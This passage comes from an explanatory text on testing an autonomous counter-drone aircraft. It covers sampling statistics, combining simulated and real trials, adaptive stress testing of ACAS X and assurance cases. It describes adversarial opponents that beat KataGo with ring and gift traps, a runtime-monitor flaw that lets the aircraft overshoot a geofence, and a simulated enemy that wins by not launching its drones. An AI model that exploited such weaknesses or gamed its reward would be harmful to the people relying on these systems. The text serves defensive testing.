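| Low light, jamming | 8% | 1,000 | 400 | 40% (37.0–43.1%) |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which *Physical AI* prefers to the textbook formula for rates near 0 or 100 per cent.

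Simply averaging the four rates gives 14 per cent, which describes no real mixture of raids. Weighting them by the expected shares gives:

0.60 × 2 + 0.20 × 6 + 0.12 × 8 + 0.08 × 40 = 6.6 per cent

On average, then, the aircraft stops 93 drones in 100 and seems to meet the requirement of 90. But it stops only 60 in 100 in low light under jamming, and the concept requires 90 in those conditions too. The enemy also controls what share of raids comes in each condition. If a quarter of raids came in low light under jamming, and the other shares fell to 50, 15 and 10 per cent, the average would drop to 87.3 drones in 100, below the requirement. Testers can work that out without new runs if they have kept the results for each condition.

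The table also shows why testers should vary conditions together. Low light alone adds 4 percentage points to the daylight rate, and jamming alone adds 6. Testers who changed only one condition at a time would therefore expect a rate of 12 per cent with both, but the actual rate is 40 per cent. A designed experiment chooses combinations that let testers separate the effect of each condition from the effects of conditions acting together. The six conditions in the test plan for live trials made 5,760 combinations. A few dozen well-chosen combinations can include every pair of settings at least once, though they could miss a fault that occurs only when three settings are combined.

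When a policy is run only a few times per task, its average success rate over all tasks can be far more precise than its rate on any one task. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, runs each policy ten times per task. The average over all tasks is fairly precise, but the success rate on a single task is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way when the policy succeeds half the time. A hundred runs per task would reduce that to about 10 percentage points.

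For measurements such as reaction time, testers can report the worst results along with the average. Vincent and colleagues use a rule under which testers who make 59 independent runs can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of all runs would be no slower than the slowest of the 59. If the slowest of 59 button presses turned the aircraft away in 0.48 seconds, testers could claim with the same confidence that the aircraft meets the half-second limit at least 95 per cent of the time. An average of 0.3 seconds wouldn't support that claim.

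The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends starting with large batches of quick simulations, then running the expensive, detailed tests under the most informative conditions rather than those in which the aircraft is already known to fail or to succeed easily. This is an efficient way to learn, but the selected tests are not typical of service. Averaging their results directly would give the wrong failure rate, so testers have to reweight them.

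### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deliberately runs dangerous conditions too often and then corrects for it. Suppose the sun shines straight into the camera in 1 per cent of encounters with light aircraft. In 10,000 ordinary runs, only about 100 would have glare. Testers could put glare into half the runs and give each run a weight:

weight = probability in service ÷ probability in the test

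A run with glare gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and a run without it gets 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. If the aircraft makes 200 wrong attacks in the 5,000 runs with glare and none in the others, the estimated rate is:

(200 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) ÷ 10,000 = 0.04 per cent

Without the weights, the estimate would have been 2 per cent, which is 50 times too high. Testers can use the same method for a continuous quantity such as the sun's angle, giving each run its own weight.

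Most of the remaining uncertainty is about ordinary encounters, those without glare. After 5,000 runs with no wrong attacks, their failure rate could still be as high as 0.06 per cent by the zero-failure formula, which is more than glare contributes to the total. A single wrong attack without glare would count as much as 99 with it and raise the estimate by half, to 0.06 per cent. Testers who oversample a known danger can easily end up with too few other runs to detect a different one.

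Calculating the weights also requires knowing how common glare is. If the true share is 3 per cent, the estimate should be 0.12 per cent. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) notes the same problem with importance sampling for self-driving cars, because the real mix of situations is hard to model and mistakes in it can bias the result. Weather records could supply the share of days with glare, but there are no equivalent records for an enemy's future actions.

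### Why more runs cannot correct a wrong simulator

All these limits describe failures in the simulator. Vincent and colleagues also give a bound for the real world:

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + difference between the two outcome distributions

For miss distances, the difference in this bound is the largest amount by which the share of simulated passes within a given distance exceeds the share of flown passes within the same distance. In the earlier comparison of 100 simulated and 100 flown engagements, every simulated pass came within 1 metre of the drone, but only 95 of the flown passes did, so the difference is 5 percentage points.

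With 3,000 simulated runs without a failure, the upper limit on the real failure rate is 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 per cent. A million such runs lower it only to 5.0003 per cent, because more runs reduce just the first term, which was already small.

Only evidence from outside the simulator can reduce the second term, the difference between simulation and reality, and any estimate of it is uncertain. Five misses in 100 flights are compatible with a true rate of about 10 per cent, so an estimate of 5 points may be too low. Vincent and colleagues accept that choosing a figure for the difference may be difficult. A report that gives the simulated failure rate to four decimal places should also give the estimated difference and the number of real flights it is based on.

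### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

The bound assumes the worst-case simulator error. If testers run the same scenarios in the simulator and the real world, they can estimate the simulator's average error and correct for it.

Suppose the team flies 50 engagements against simulated drones and the aircraft succeeds in 46, or 92 per cent. The team then reproduces those engagements in software, with the same winds and starting positions, and the simulator predicts 47 successes, or 94 per cent. In 2,000 other simulated engagements from the same mix of conditions, the success rate is 90 per cent. Because the simulator was 2 points too optimistic on the flown engagements, the team subtracts 2 from 90 and estimates the success rate at 88 per cent. The flights alone suggested that the aircraft met the requirement, but the simulator results indicate that the 50 flown engagements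 happened to be rather easy.

This is prediction-powered inference, a method that other sciences use to combine a few expert labels with many computer predictions. The older method of control variates is similar but scales the correction:

estimate = real average − β × (simulated average on the flown engagements − simulated average on the others)

With β = 1, the result is again 88 per cent. If the simulator is only a weak guide, β should be smaller. With the best choice of β, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that the variance of the estimate is the variance from *n* real trials alone multiplied by:

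1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n)

Here *k* is the number of extra simulations, and ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. With 50 real flights and 2,000 extra simulations, a correlation of 0.9 makes the estimate as precise as one from 238 real flights alone. A correlation of 0.5 makes it as precise as one from 66, and with zero correlation the simulations add no precision.

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, tried this on a self-driving car. They estimated how close it came to other vehicles at junctions, using 138 real drives, reconstructions of those drives and 781 further simulations. The correlation between the real drives and their reconstructions was above 0.9. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision.

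For a walking robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, so the simulator hardly helped. The team then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 paired trials could replace 200 real ones. But training the model had taken another 50 paired trials, so the method reduced the total by only about five trials.

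Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim, their version of prediction-powered inference, on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. Each estimate used 60 objects that the arm handled both in reality and in simulation. For one policy, adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the interval for its average score from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching that width with real trials alone would have required more of them, so the simulations reduced the number needed by just over a quarter. For another policy, 2,100 extra simulations reduced it by about a fifth.

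On easier starting positions, the second policy scored 98 per cent and adding simulated runs didn't help. The simulator couldn't predict which few attempts would fail, so the correction had about twice the variance of the real scores. Combining real and simulated runs helps only when the correction varies less than the real scores.

This is a serious limitation for a weapon. The method could help test whether the aircraft stops 90 drones in 100, because there are enough misses to compare. It would be far less useful for showing that wrong attacks are rarer than 1 in 10,000, because a few dozen flights would almost certainly include none.

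The methods also make assumptions about how testers choose scenarios. SureSim's guarantee requires the real and simulated scenarios to come from the same distribution, but the team took its extra simulated objects from a different collection, so the guarantee depends on the two collections being alike. Luo and colleagues warn that real data often over-represent interesting or dangerous cases, and that their method estimates only an average. Badithela and colleagues object that, with few real trials, control variates can underestimate the variance, producing intervals that miss the true value too often.

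Later papers apply or modify these methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the paired procedure to assess how well robot hands perform delicate tasks. *X4Val* (2026) removes the need for matched runs by training a neural network to predict real results from other data. This would suit a base that has many simulations but no record of the exact wind on each flight, though Chen and Weng note that the *X4Val* guarantee holds only for large samples.

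Chen and Weng's own method uses a bank of simulators to place imaginary bets on each real trial before testers see the result. It then uses the winning bets to rule out possible success rates. A bad simulator widens the resulting interval but doesn't invalidate it, because only real trials count as evidence. In their tests, the intervals were about 52 per cent narrower on average than those from other methods, and about 32 per cent narrower with 30 trials or fewer. The protection against bad simulators makes this the most attractive of the methods for safety claims, although it still needs real trials that represent service conditions.

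### Comparing the aircraft with operators and with other policies

A commander may care less about the aircraft's failure rate than about whether it performs better than the gun crew it would replace. The fairest way to compare them is to test both on the same engagements with the same sensor pictures, and have assessors score the recordings without knowing whether each shows the aircraft or the crew.

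Such comparisons need more trials than people expect. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, gives an example in which one policy's success rate is 18 percentage points higher after 20 trials each, but the other policy still has a more than one-in-ten chance of being better.

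Ten human crews that each complete 40 engagements don't provide 400 independent results, because one very good crew affects 40 of them. Crews also get tired, learn the scenarios and know that nobody will die in a simulator. Testers should compare results by condition as well as overall, because the autonomous aircraft might stop more drones than the crews but still attack light aircraft at dusk that any crew would recognise.

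Vincent and colleagues show how much luck can also affect the choice of the best of several policies. If testers calculate a 95 per cent limit for each of *m* policies and keep the policy with the lowest limit, their confidence in that limit may fall to 0.95 to the power *m*, which is 36 per cent for 20 policies. To keep 95 per cent confidence in that case without a fresh test of the winner, testers need a limit of about 6/n instead of 3/n for a policy with no failures, so they need twice as many runs to reach the same limit.

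The same problem develops when engineers repeatedly test a policy on one set of scenarios and change the training in response to its failures. After ten rounds, the policy may handle those 10,000 scenarios very well but new ones no better than before. A fixed set is still the best way to tell whether a new version has got worse, because only the policy has changed. To estimate the failure rate in service, an independent team should keep a second set that the developers never see, and replace any scenarios whose results it shares with them.

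### Failure rates too low to test

Safety engineers sometimes want failure rates far below 1 in 10,000. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't demonstrate such rates. They use the example of a requirement of 1 failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, testers would expect to wait 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

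They also rejected two proposed shortcuts, one of which is to fix faults as they appear and predict the final failure rate from the trend. In an experiment they cite, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will almost never fail together. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Two camera networks trained on the same pictures would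 probably share mistakes too.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception to their argument, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A modern simulator does not extend this exception to the airfield aircraft, even though it could complete enough runs. Showing a failure rate of 1 in a billion engagements would take about 3 billion clean runs, which a hundred computers working at 100 times normal speed could complete in about 104 days. But the result would apply to the real aircraft only if the simulated and real failure rates differed by less than 1 in a billion, and checking that would take billions of real flights.

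In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that testers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with Littlewood's conclusion, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". A modest level can still be useful, since an error rate of 1 in 100 at dusk is easy to measure and finding it could save a pilot.

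Engineers can bound the rate of rarer accidents by combining a measured failure rate with a proof. Suppose testing shows that the policy heads into the helicopter lane on at most 1 flight in 1,000, and reviewers are 99 per cent sure that the runtime monitor guarding the lane has no faults. The aircraft should then enter the lane on at most about 1 flight in 100,000, provided the reviewers' doubts about the monitor are unrelated to their doubts about the policy. The 99 per cent is a judgement, so reviewers should record their reasons for it, including how far they trust the position readings.

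## Searching for failures that ordinary sampling misses

An average failure rate describes what happens when conditions occur in the expected proportions. Weather roughly follows those proportions, but an enemy can deliberately repeat a rare condition that causes failures. Suppose the airfield aircraft always misses drones that weave in a particular rhythm, which happens by chance in 1 engagement in 100,000. A test of 30,000 random engagements has a 74 per cent chance of never including that rhythm, and the average would hardly change if it did. But once an enemy discovers the rhythm, every drone can fly it and get through.

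Testers therefore also need to search for failures deliberately. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends adversarial testing, in which simulated enemy forces and AI probe for weaknesses. The guidebook also warns that assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. Because these tests are deliberately chosen, their results can't be used directly to estimate a failure rate.

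### Boundaries and outliers

In the simplest searches, testers look for conditions where performance changes quickly. Suppose the camera network labels 99 in 100 light aircraft correctly when the sun is 40 degrees from the camera's line of sight, but only 70 in 100 when the sun is directly behind them. Testers run a batch halfway between, at 20 degrees, and get 98. They then get 75 at 10 degrees and 96 at 15, so the drop is mostly between 10 and 15 degrees, where live flights would be most informative.

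Halving the range like this assumes that conditions get steadily harder in one direction. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that this assumption generally fails for driving software, so passing a dangerous test doesn't guarantee passing a milder one. For example, glare from a wet runway might cause a second drop at 60 degrees. Testers should scatter some batches across the whole range before concentrating on one boundary.

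Outlier searches look for unusual runs, including successful ones. If the aircraft takes an average of 0.30 seconds to turn away after the button press, with a standard deviation of 0.03, a run that takes 0.48 seconds is six standard deviations above the average. It still meets the half-second limit, so a count of failures would miss it. The recording might show that the processor was busy saving video, and a longer video might push the delay over the limit.

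### Minimising a safety margin

Falsification treats the search as an optimisation problem. Testers first replace "pass" and "fail" with a margin, such as the drone's closest distance to the helicopter lane, which becomes negative if the drone enters the lane. A program then varies the wind, the delays and the drone's route, favouring changes that reduce the margin. If a change brings the drone within 20 metres of the lane instead of 80, the program can search further in that direction, which it couldn't do if both runs were recorded only as passes.

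This can find failures quickly, but some of them will be absurd. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into another car's lane at the last moment. No driving software could prevent that collision, so designers learn little from finding it. Their method searches for the most likely failure instead of the most severe one.

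### How adaptive stress testing works

In adaptive stress testing, a second learner controls the disturbances around the system, such as gusts, sensor faults and the movements of other aircraft. Its objective is to find the disturbances *x* that maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

among runs that end in failure. Here *s* is the state of the simulation at each step, and *p* is the probability of that disturbance in that state. At every step, the learner receives the logarithm of the probability, so adding the rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. At the end, it receives a large bonus for a failure or loses points in proportion to how far the run was from one.

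To illustrate a search, suppose the airfield aircraft's runtime monitor turns the aircraft away 210 metres from the lane. This distance allows for the strongest tailwind in the concept, 12 metres a second, and includes 10 metres for position error. The monitor also has a flaw that makes it keep using the last position reading if the readings stop.

The drone initially flies parallel to the lane, and the aircraft chases it 300 metres from the boundary. With invented probabilities, the drone turns towards the lane in 1 engagement in 20, the air is still in half of them, and the full tailwind blows towards the lane in 1 in 50. The position readings stop during any given second with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A breach earns 100 points, and each metre of clearance costs 1 point. If the drone turns and the readings are otherwise accurate, the learner could find these runs:

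| Wind | Position readings | Closest distance to the lane | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | Normal | 65 m | 1 in 40 | −68.7 |
| Tailwind | Normal | 10 m | 1 in 1,000 | −16.9 |
| Still | Stop for 1 second | 15 m | 1 in 40,000 | −25.6 |
| Tailwind | Stop for 1 second | 52 m past the boundary | 1 in a million | 86.2 |
| Tailwind | Stop for 3 seconds | 176 m past the boundary | 1 in a trillion | 72.4 |

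The tailwind alone leaves 10 metres to spare. In that wind the aircraft covers 62 metres during a one-second gap in the readings, so it goes 52 metres too far. The breach occurs only when the turn, the wind and the gap coincide, and 30,000 ordinary runs would have only a 3 per cent chance of producing it.

The learner starts with random tries, which show that the turn brings the aircraft closer to the lane and that adding the tailwind brings it closer still. It then spends more of its runs on variations of that case, while still trying some neglected ones. After finding a breach, it looks for a more likely one. A search that only minimised the margin would select the last row of the table, although that row is a million times less likely than the one above.

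The learner can search for failures without access to the policy's internal workings. Computers generate "random" gusts from a starting number called a seed, and the same seeds always produce the same gusts. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the learner can therefore choose seeds instead of controlling every part of a complicated simulator. The simulator only has to report how likely each step was, whether a failure occurred and how close the run came to one. If a developer supplied the software in sealed form, testers could still search it for failures and replay any they found exactly.

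### The search for near misses in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They tested a version for crewed aircraft, which tells pilots to climb, descend or level off. The US aviation regulator supplied it as compiled software whose internal state they couldn't see.

The team drew the starting positions for two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model based on national radar data. The simulated sensors had no errors, and pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The learner controlled how the pilots flew when no instruction was in force, and some of their movements when one was. The team counted a failure when the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

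In two-aircraft encounters, the search ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting positions and found near misses from 18 of the positions. Random simulation on the same computer, with the same time limits, found none. With three aircraft, the search found near misses from 25 of 100 positions. These figures measure how well the search finds failures and do not estimate the danger of flying. In one set of about six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-miss probability of about 1.7 in 10,000.

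Many failures had several causes. In one, two aircraft passed through the same altitude while one pilot was still reacting to an order to climb. By the time the pilot obeyed, the aircraft was below the other one and climbed towards it. Other failures required such aggressive flying that the team judged them extremely unlikely in practice. Earlier warnings could prevent some of these failures but would also produce more unnecessary alerts.

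One of the three-aircraft failures was a design fault. Aircraft agree in pairs on which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it, but in these encounters all three received conflicting messages. The developers already knew about the fault and were working on it. The search found it independently, which is good evidence that the method works.

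The team also searched for cases in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. Among 27,000 paths from 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 near misses. When it searched for cases in which only TCAS failed, it found 39. The results are consistent with other evidence that ACAS X is safer overall, but they also include situations in which TCAS was better. After retraining the airfield policy, testers could compare the old and new versions in the same way.

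*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to maritime systems whose internal workings testers can't see.

### Trained opponents against Go programs

The learner in those searches produced disturbances with known probabilities, but it could also play an enemy that chooses its moves freely. The best evidence of what such an enemy can find comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

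The Go program KataGo is extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, became the first person to beat it in an official game, with a two-stone head start (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

Wang and colleagues trained opponents against a fixed version of KataGo, a program that plays Go. The opponents could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first opponent got KataGo to end the game too early and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. After the team added a rule against ending early, the same opponent lost all 1,000 games.

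A new opponent, trained with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The opponent won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, more than enough to beat the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions a move, the opponent still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically predicted its own victory with over 99 per cent confidence until shortly before the capture.

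The opponent played Go so poorly that it lost even to amateurs. The weakness didn't depend on the added rule, because the opponent still won 97.3 per cent of games without it.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on examples of the ring trap. The old opponent almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 positions a move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested stronger defences by training new attackers against each one:

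| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training on hand-made examples | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| More training on hand-made examples | A "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A long ring | 512 | 81% |
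| A different type of neural network | A ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, unlike the ring, the program gave away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition stopped it from recapturing. Some defences made attacks harder. The long ring won only 4 per cent of games when the defended program examined 4,096 positions a move, and each defence worked well against the attacks used to train it. But small changes to the ring, which a human could handle easily, defeated the program again.

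Both teams suggested training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this approach made policies in a fighting game harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent still beat each of them more than half the time. Human players could also beat them fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

### What carries over to a military policy

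An enemy in the field has much less access than the Go researchers had. The attacker that found the ring trained for 2,223 days of graphics-processor time against an exact copy of KataGo's network. An enemy that sends four drones a night gets about 1,460 tries a year, loses equipment in most of them and sees only part of what happens. Wind and sensor errors would also spoil an attack that depends on precise timing. So the Go win rates don't predict how often an enemy would beat the airfield aircraft.

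But using an attack doesn't always require as much access as finding it. A strong Go player on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring trap from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. People also used the trap against other Go programs. An enemy might learn an attack by studying recordings of raids, capturing an aircraft that missed its target, or testing ideas on a policy of its own.

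Some conditions favour the attacker more in the field than in Go. A Go player can only place a stone or pass, while an enemy can change its drones' shape, speed, numbers and timing, and jam the sensors. Looking ahead before moving also made ordinary Go programs harder to beat, and the airfield policy doesn't look ahead.

Test teams should use their greater access to the policy by training one simulated enemy against an exact copy of it. They can give a second simulated enemy only the recordings that a real enemy might have. A weakness that appears only with the exact copy still needs repair, but one that the second enemy finds from 20 recordings is more urgent. Both enemies need a fixed limit on the number of tries so that results can be compared between versions of the policy.

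The simulated enemy also needs the right goal. If it is rewarded only for reducing the number of drones the aircraft destroys, it may learn not to launch its drones. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls such behaviour self-sabotage, because the opponent harms its own interests to make the other side fail. Rewarding the enemy when its drones reach a building would produce more useful attacks.

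### From a discovered failure to a repair

The guidebook advises testers to document what caused each failure and how to reproduce it. For the geofence breach, rerunning the simulation with the same seeds should produce the same 52-metre overshoot. Testers would then repeat the run on the real onboard computer to check whether the fault occurs only in the simulator.

The next task is to find out which parts of the run caused the failure. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends generating similar failures and looking for the smallest change that avoids the failure. In the full tailwind, the 10 spare metres last only 0.16 seconds, so any gap in the readings longer than that at the wrong moment would cause a breach, not just the one-second gap that the search found.

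Engineers should estimate the probability of the breach twice, once as an accident and once as an attack. As an accident, its probability is 1 in a million. But an enemy can jam the position readings and order the drone to turn, which leaves only the wind to chance and raises the probability to 1 in 50. An enemy that waits for a windy night can remove that uncertainty too. Jamming also tends to last, so multiplying the 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the reading in each second would badly underestimate the risk of a three-second gap.

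Not every simulated failure is worth testing live. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), from researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, notes that failures in a simulator often don't occur in the real system. Its method uses a few real results to correct the simulator's predictions and choose the next scenarios to try. On driving and robot tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other methods. For the airfield aircraft, testers could run a safe live test by putting the geofence over empty land and briefly cutting off the position readings.

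A better repair would be for the monitor to assume that the aircraft has moved 62 metres closer to the lane for every second without a reading. Aircraft far from the lane could then continue the chase, while those near it would turn away in time. The more obvious repair, making the aircraft break off whenever the readings stop, would also protect the lane, but it would let an enemy turn back every interceptor with a brief burst of jamming.

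Repairing one weakness can leave or expose another, as an experiment outside defence illustrates. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut successful attacks at the network's weakest point from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the retrained network, found a different weak point that accounted for most of its successes. The network's accuracy on ordinary data also fell, from about 96 to 94.5 per cent.

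To retest the airfield aircraft, testers replay the original failure and its variations, then run a fresh sample of ordinary engagements to check that the aircraft still stops enough drones. They also start a new search against the repaired version, because continuing the old one might only explore the same area. They then add the failure to the tests that every later version must pass. Reviewing all the failures together can reveal a shared cause, such as several pieces of code that keep using old sensor readings.

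### When a search finds nothing

If a search finds no failure, either none exists under the conditions it could vary or the search missed one. Lee and colleagues could not tell which was true of the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which their search found no near miss. A search that couldn't stop the position readings would never have found the geofence breach.

Restarting a search from different points helps, because a search that finds one weakness tends to keep using it. A comment on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go* suggests that any one attacker will find one or two flaws in a Go program and miss many others. Years of ordinary use are not a substitute for deliberate search. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the Go program KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before their attacks.

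A report on a search that found no failures should list what the search could change, how many runs it made and which version of the software it tested. Testers can check the search by planting known faults in a copy of the software. If the search finds only three of ten planted faults, finding none in the real version is weak evidence that it has none. Finding all ten makes the evidence stronger, but engineers can plant only the kinds of faults they have already imagined.

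## Live tests, the decision to field and review after a change

In the simulator, the airfield aircraft's operator always reacts in two seconds, and the jammer does only what its programmer expected. A live operational test uses a real crew, real jamming and people trying to get drones past the aircraft. The service's operational test agency runs the test, and the results go to the officials who decide whether to field the aircraft.

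### What live testing adds

Suppose the agency takes the complete system to a desert range for ten days and 40 flights. Four airmen who have taken the normal two-week course operate it, while the engineers who built it stay out of the control room. A unit of drone pilots plays the enemy and chooses its own routes and times. As before, the details and figures are invented.

On 6 of the 40 flights, the operator's call-off signal doesn't get through because the base's own jammer, which blocks the radio links of enemy drones, also blocks the aircraft's. Nobody had put the jammer in the simulator because it belongs to another unit.

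On the third day, the opposing pilots notice that the aircraft turns away near the helicopter lane, and from then on they fly along the lane. The engineers already knew this was possible, but they learn from the trial that an enemy could work it out in three days just by watching.

The concept also requires trained operators to notice 8 in 10 wrong labels in time to press the button. Wrong labels are too rare to wait for, so the testers secretly feed in 80 of them. The airmen catch 33 of 40 in the first four hours of a shift, but only 22 of 40 in the last four. With only four people tested, the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop is a good reason to shorten the shifts.

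Forty flights are too few to measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. They are most useful for finding what the simulator lacks, such as the friendly jammer. Engineers can then add the jammer to the simulator and rerun thousands of engagements.

### What a test plan must contain

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning until test methods mature. It therefore covers the airfield aircraft's camera network but apparently not the policy that determines when it attacks. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic testing of the whole weapon, but testers have no detailed procedure for the policy.

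The test strategy and the detailed test plans must include the following, among other things:

| Required content | What it could mean for the airfield aircraft |
|---|---|
| A "model card" and a "data card" | The camera network is weak at dusk, and only 60 of its 30,000 helicopter pictures show dusk |
| How the test data differ from the training data | Half the test pictures come from other airfields and seasons |
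| When and how often engineers train the model | After every 500 new pictures, and never during a test |
| Conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits | Fog, jamming, or false pictures planted in the training data |
| How testers will assess the crew and machine together | Operators predict the aircraft's next action and try to spot mistakes |
| Which data are real and which are synthetic | Real light aircraft, drawn helicopters |
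| A plan for monitoring the system | Snow or a new camera may require more tests |

The manual also separates four sets of data. Engineers train the model on one set and tune it on another. Developers and testers share a third set, so that both measure the model in the same way. The testers withhold the fourth from the developers, and it must include examples unlike those in training. The programme manager and the test organisations jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test sets.

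Testers can't judge the camera network without access to its training data, trained weights and training method, so under the manual, test organisations seek that access through the contract. If a service doesn't ask for access then, the supplier may later charge heavily for it or refuse to provide it.

Monitoring continues after fielding. Test organisations must support measures such as automatic alerts, a way to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. They must also help to detect data drift, a change in what the system's sensors pick up, promptly. After the first snow, for example, the share of objects that the camera network labels with less than 70 per cent confidence might rise from 4 to 11 per cent. At 200 objects a day, that is 22 objects instead of 8, which the base would notice within a few days. Wrong attacks would reveal a problem much more slowly,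 because at the rate the concept permits there would be one about every 50 days.

Going back to an earlier version isn't always safe. The version from last summer may never have seen snow either.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

By this stage the evidence is spread over perhaps a dozen reports by people who rarely meet. An assurance case combines this evidence into one argument. It starts with a claim about a stated use of the system and divides that claim into sub-claims, each with its own evidence.

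For the airfield aircraft, the main claim could be: "With version 12 of its software and a trained operator, the aircraft is safe and effective enough to defend this airfield by day, in winds of up to 12 metres a second." The rest could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| It stops enough drones | Simulated engagements and 50 flights | The simulated results are mostly for single drones |
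| It doesn't attack crewed aircraft | 10,000 simulated passes; width and transponder checks in protected code | Helicopters seen head-on with their transponders off |
| It stays out of the helicopter lane | Proof of the runtime monitor; search for failures; live test of the repair | The proof assumes accurate position readings |
| The operator can call it off | Code analysis; timed button presses; live trial | Tired operators and the base's own jammer |
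| The aircraft on the base is the one that testers examined | Fingerprints of the code and the trained numbers | Parts replaced during maintenance |

The main claim fails if any of its five sub-claims fails. If reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each sub-claim but don't know how their doubts are related, they can be only 100 − 5 × 5 = 75 per cent sure of the main claim.

The weakest point here is the case of a head-on helicopter with its transponder off, which the width and transponder checks can both miss. Another 10,000 simulated passes wouldn't help much, because it is uncertain whether the network reacts to simulated helicopters as it does to real ones.

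The official who decides doesn't have to choose between approving everything and refusing. A decision to field the aircraft with restrictions could read:

- The lawyers' conditions apply, so the aircraft may attack by itself only in daylight.
- Helicopters keep their transponders on near the base.
- The base's jammer stays off the aircraft's radio band.
- Operators work for at most four hours at a time.
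- The approval covers version 12 at this airfield and ends after six months.

The transponder rule depends on people remembering it, so engineers should back it with code that keeps the aircraft on the ground whenever an expected helicopter isn't broadcasting. The official should also read the evidence about raids of four drones before signing, because the base can't restrict how many the enemy sends.

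People can complete an assurance case without properly looking for dangers. Britain's defence safety standard requires an assurance case about safety, called a safety case. The Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger. One remedy is to have someone other than the author write down every reason the main claim might be false.

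### The Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft

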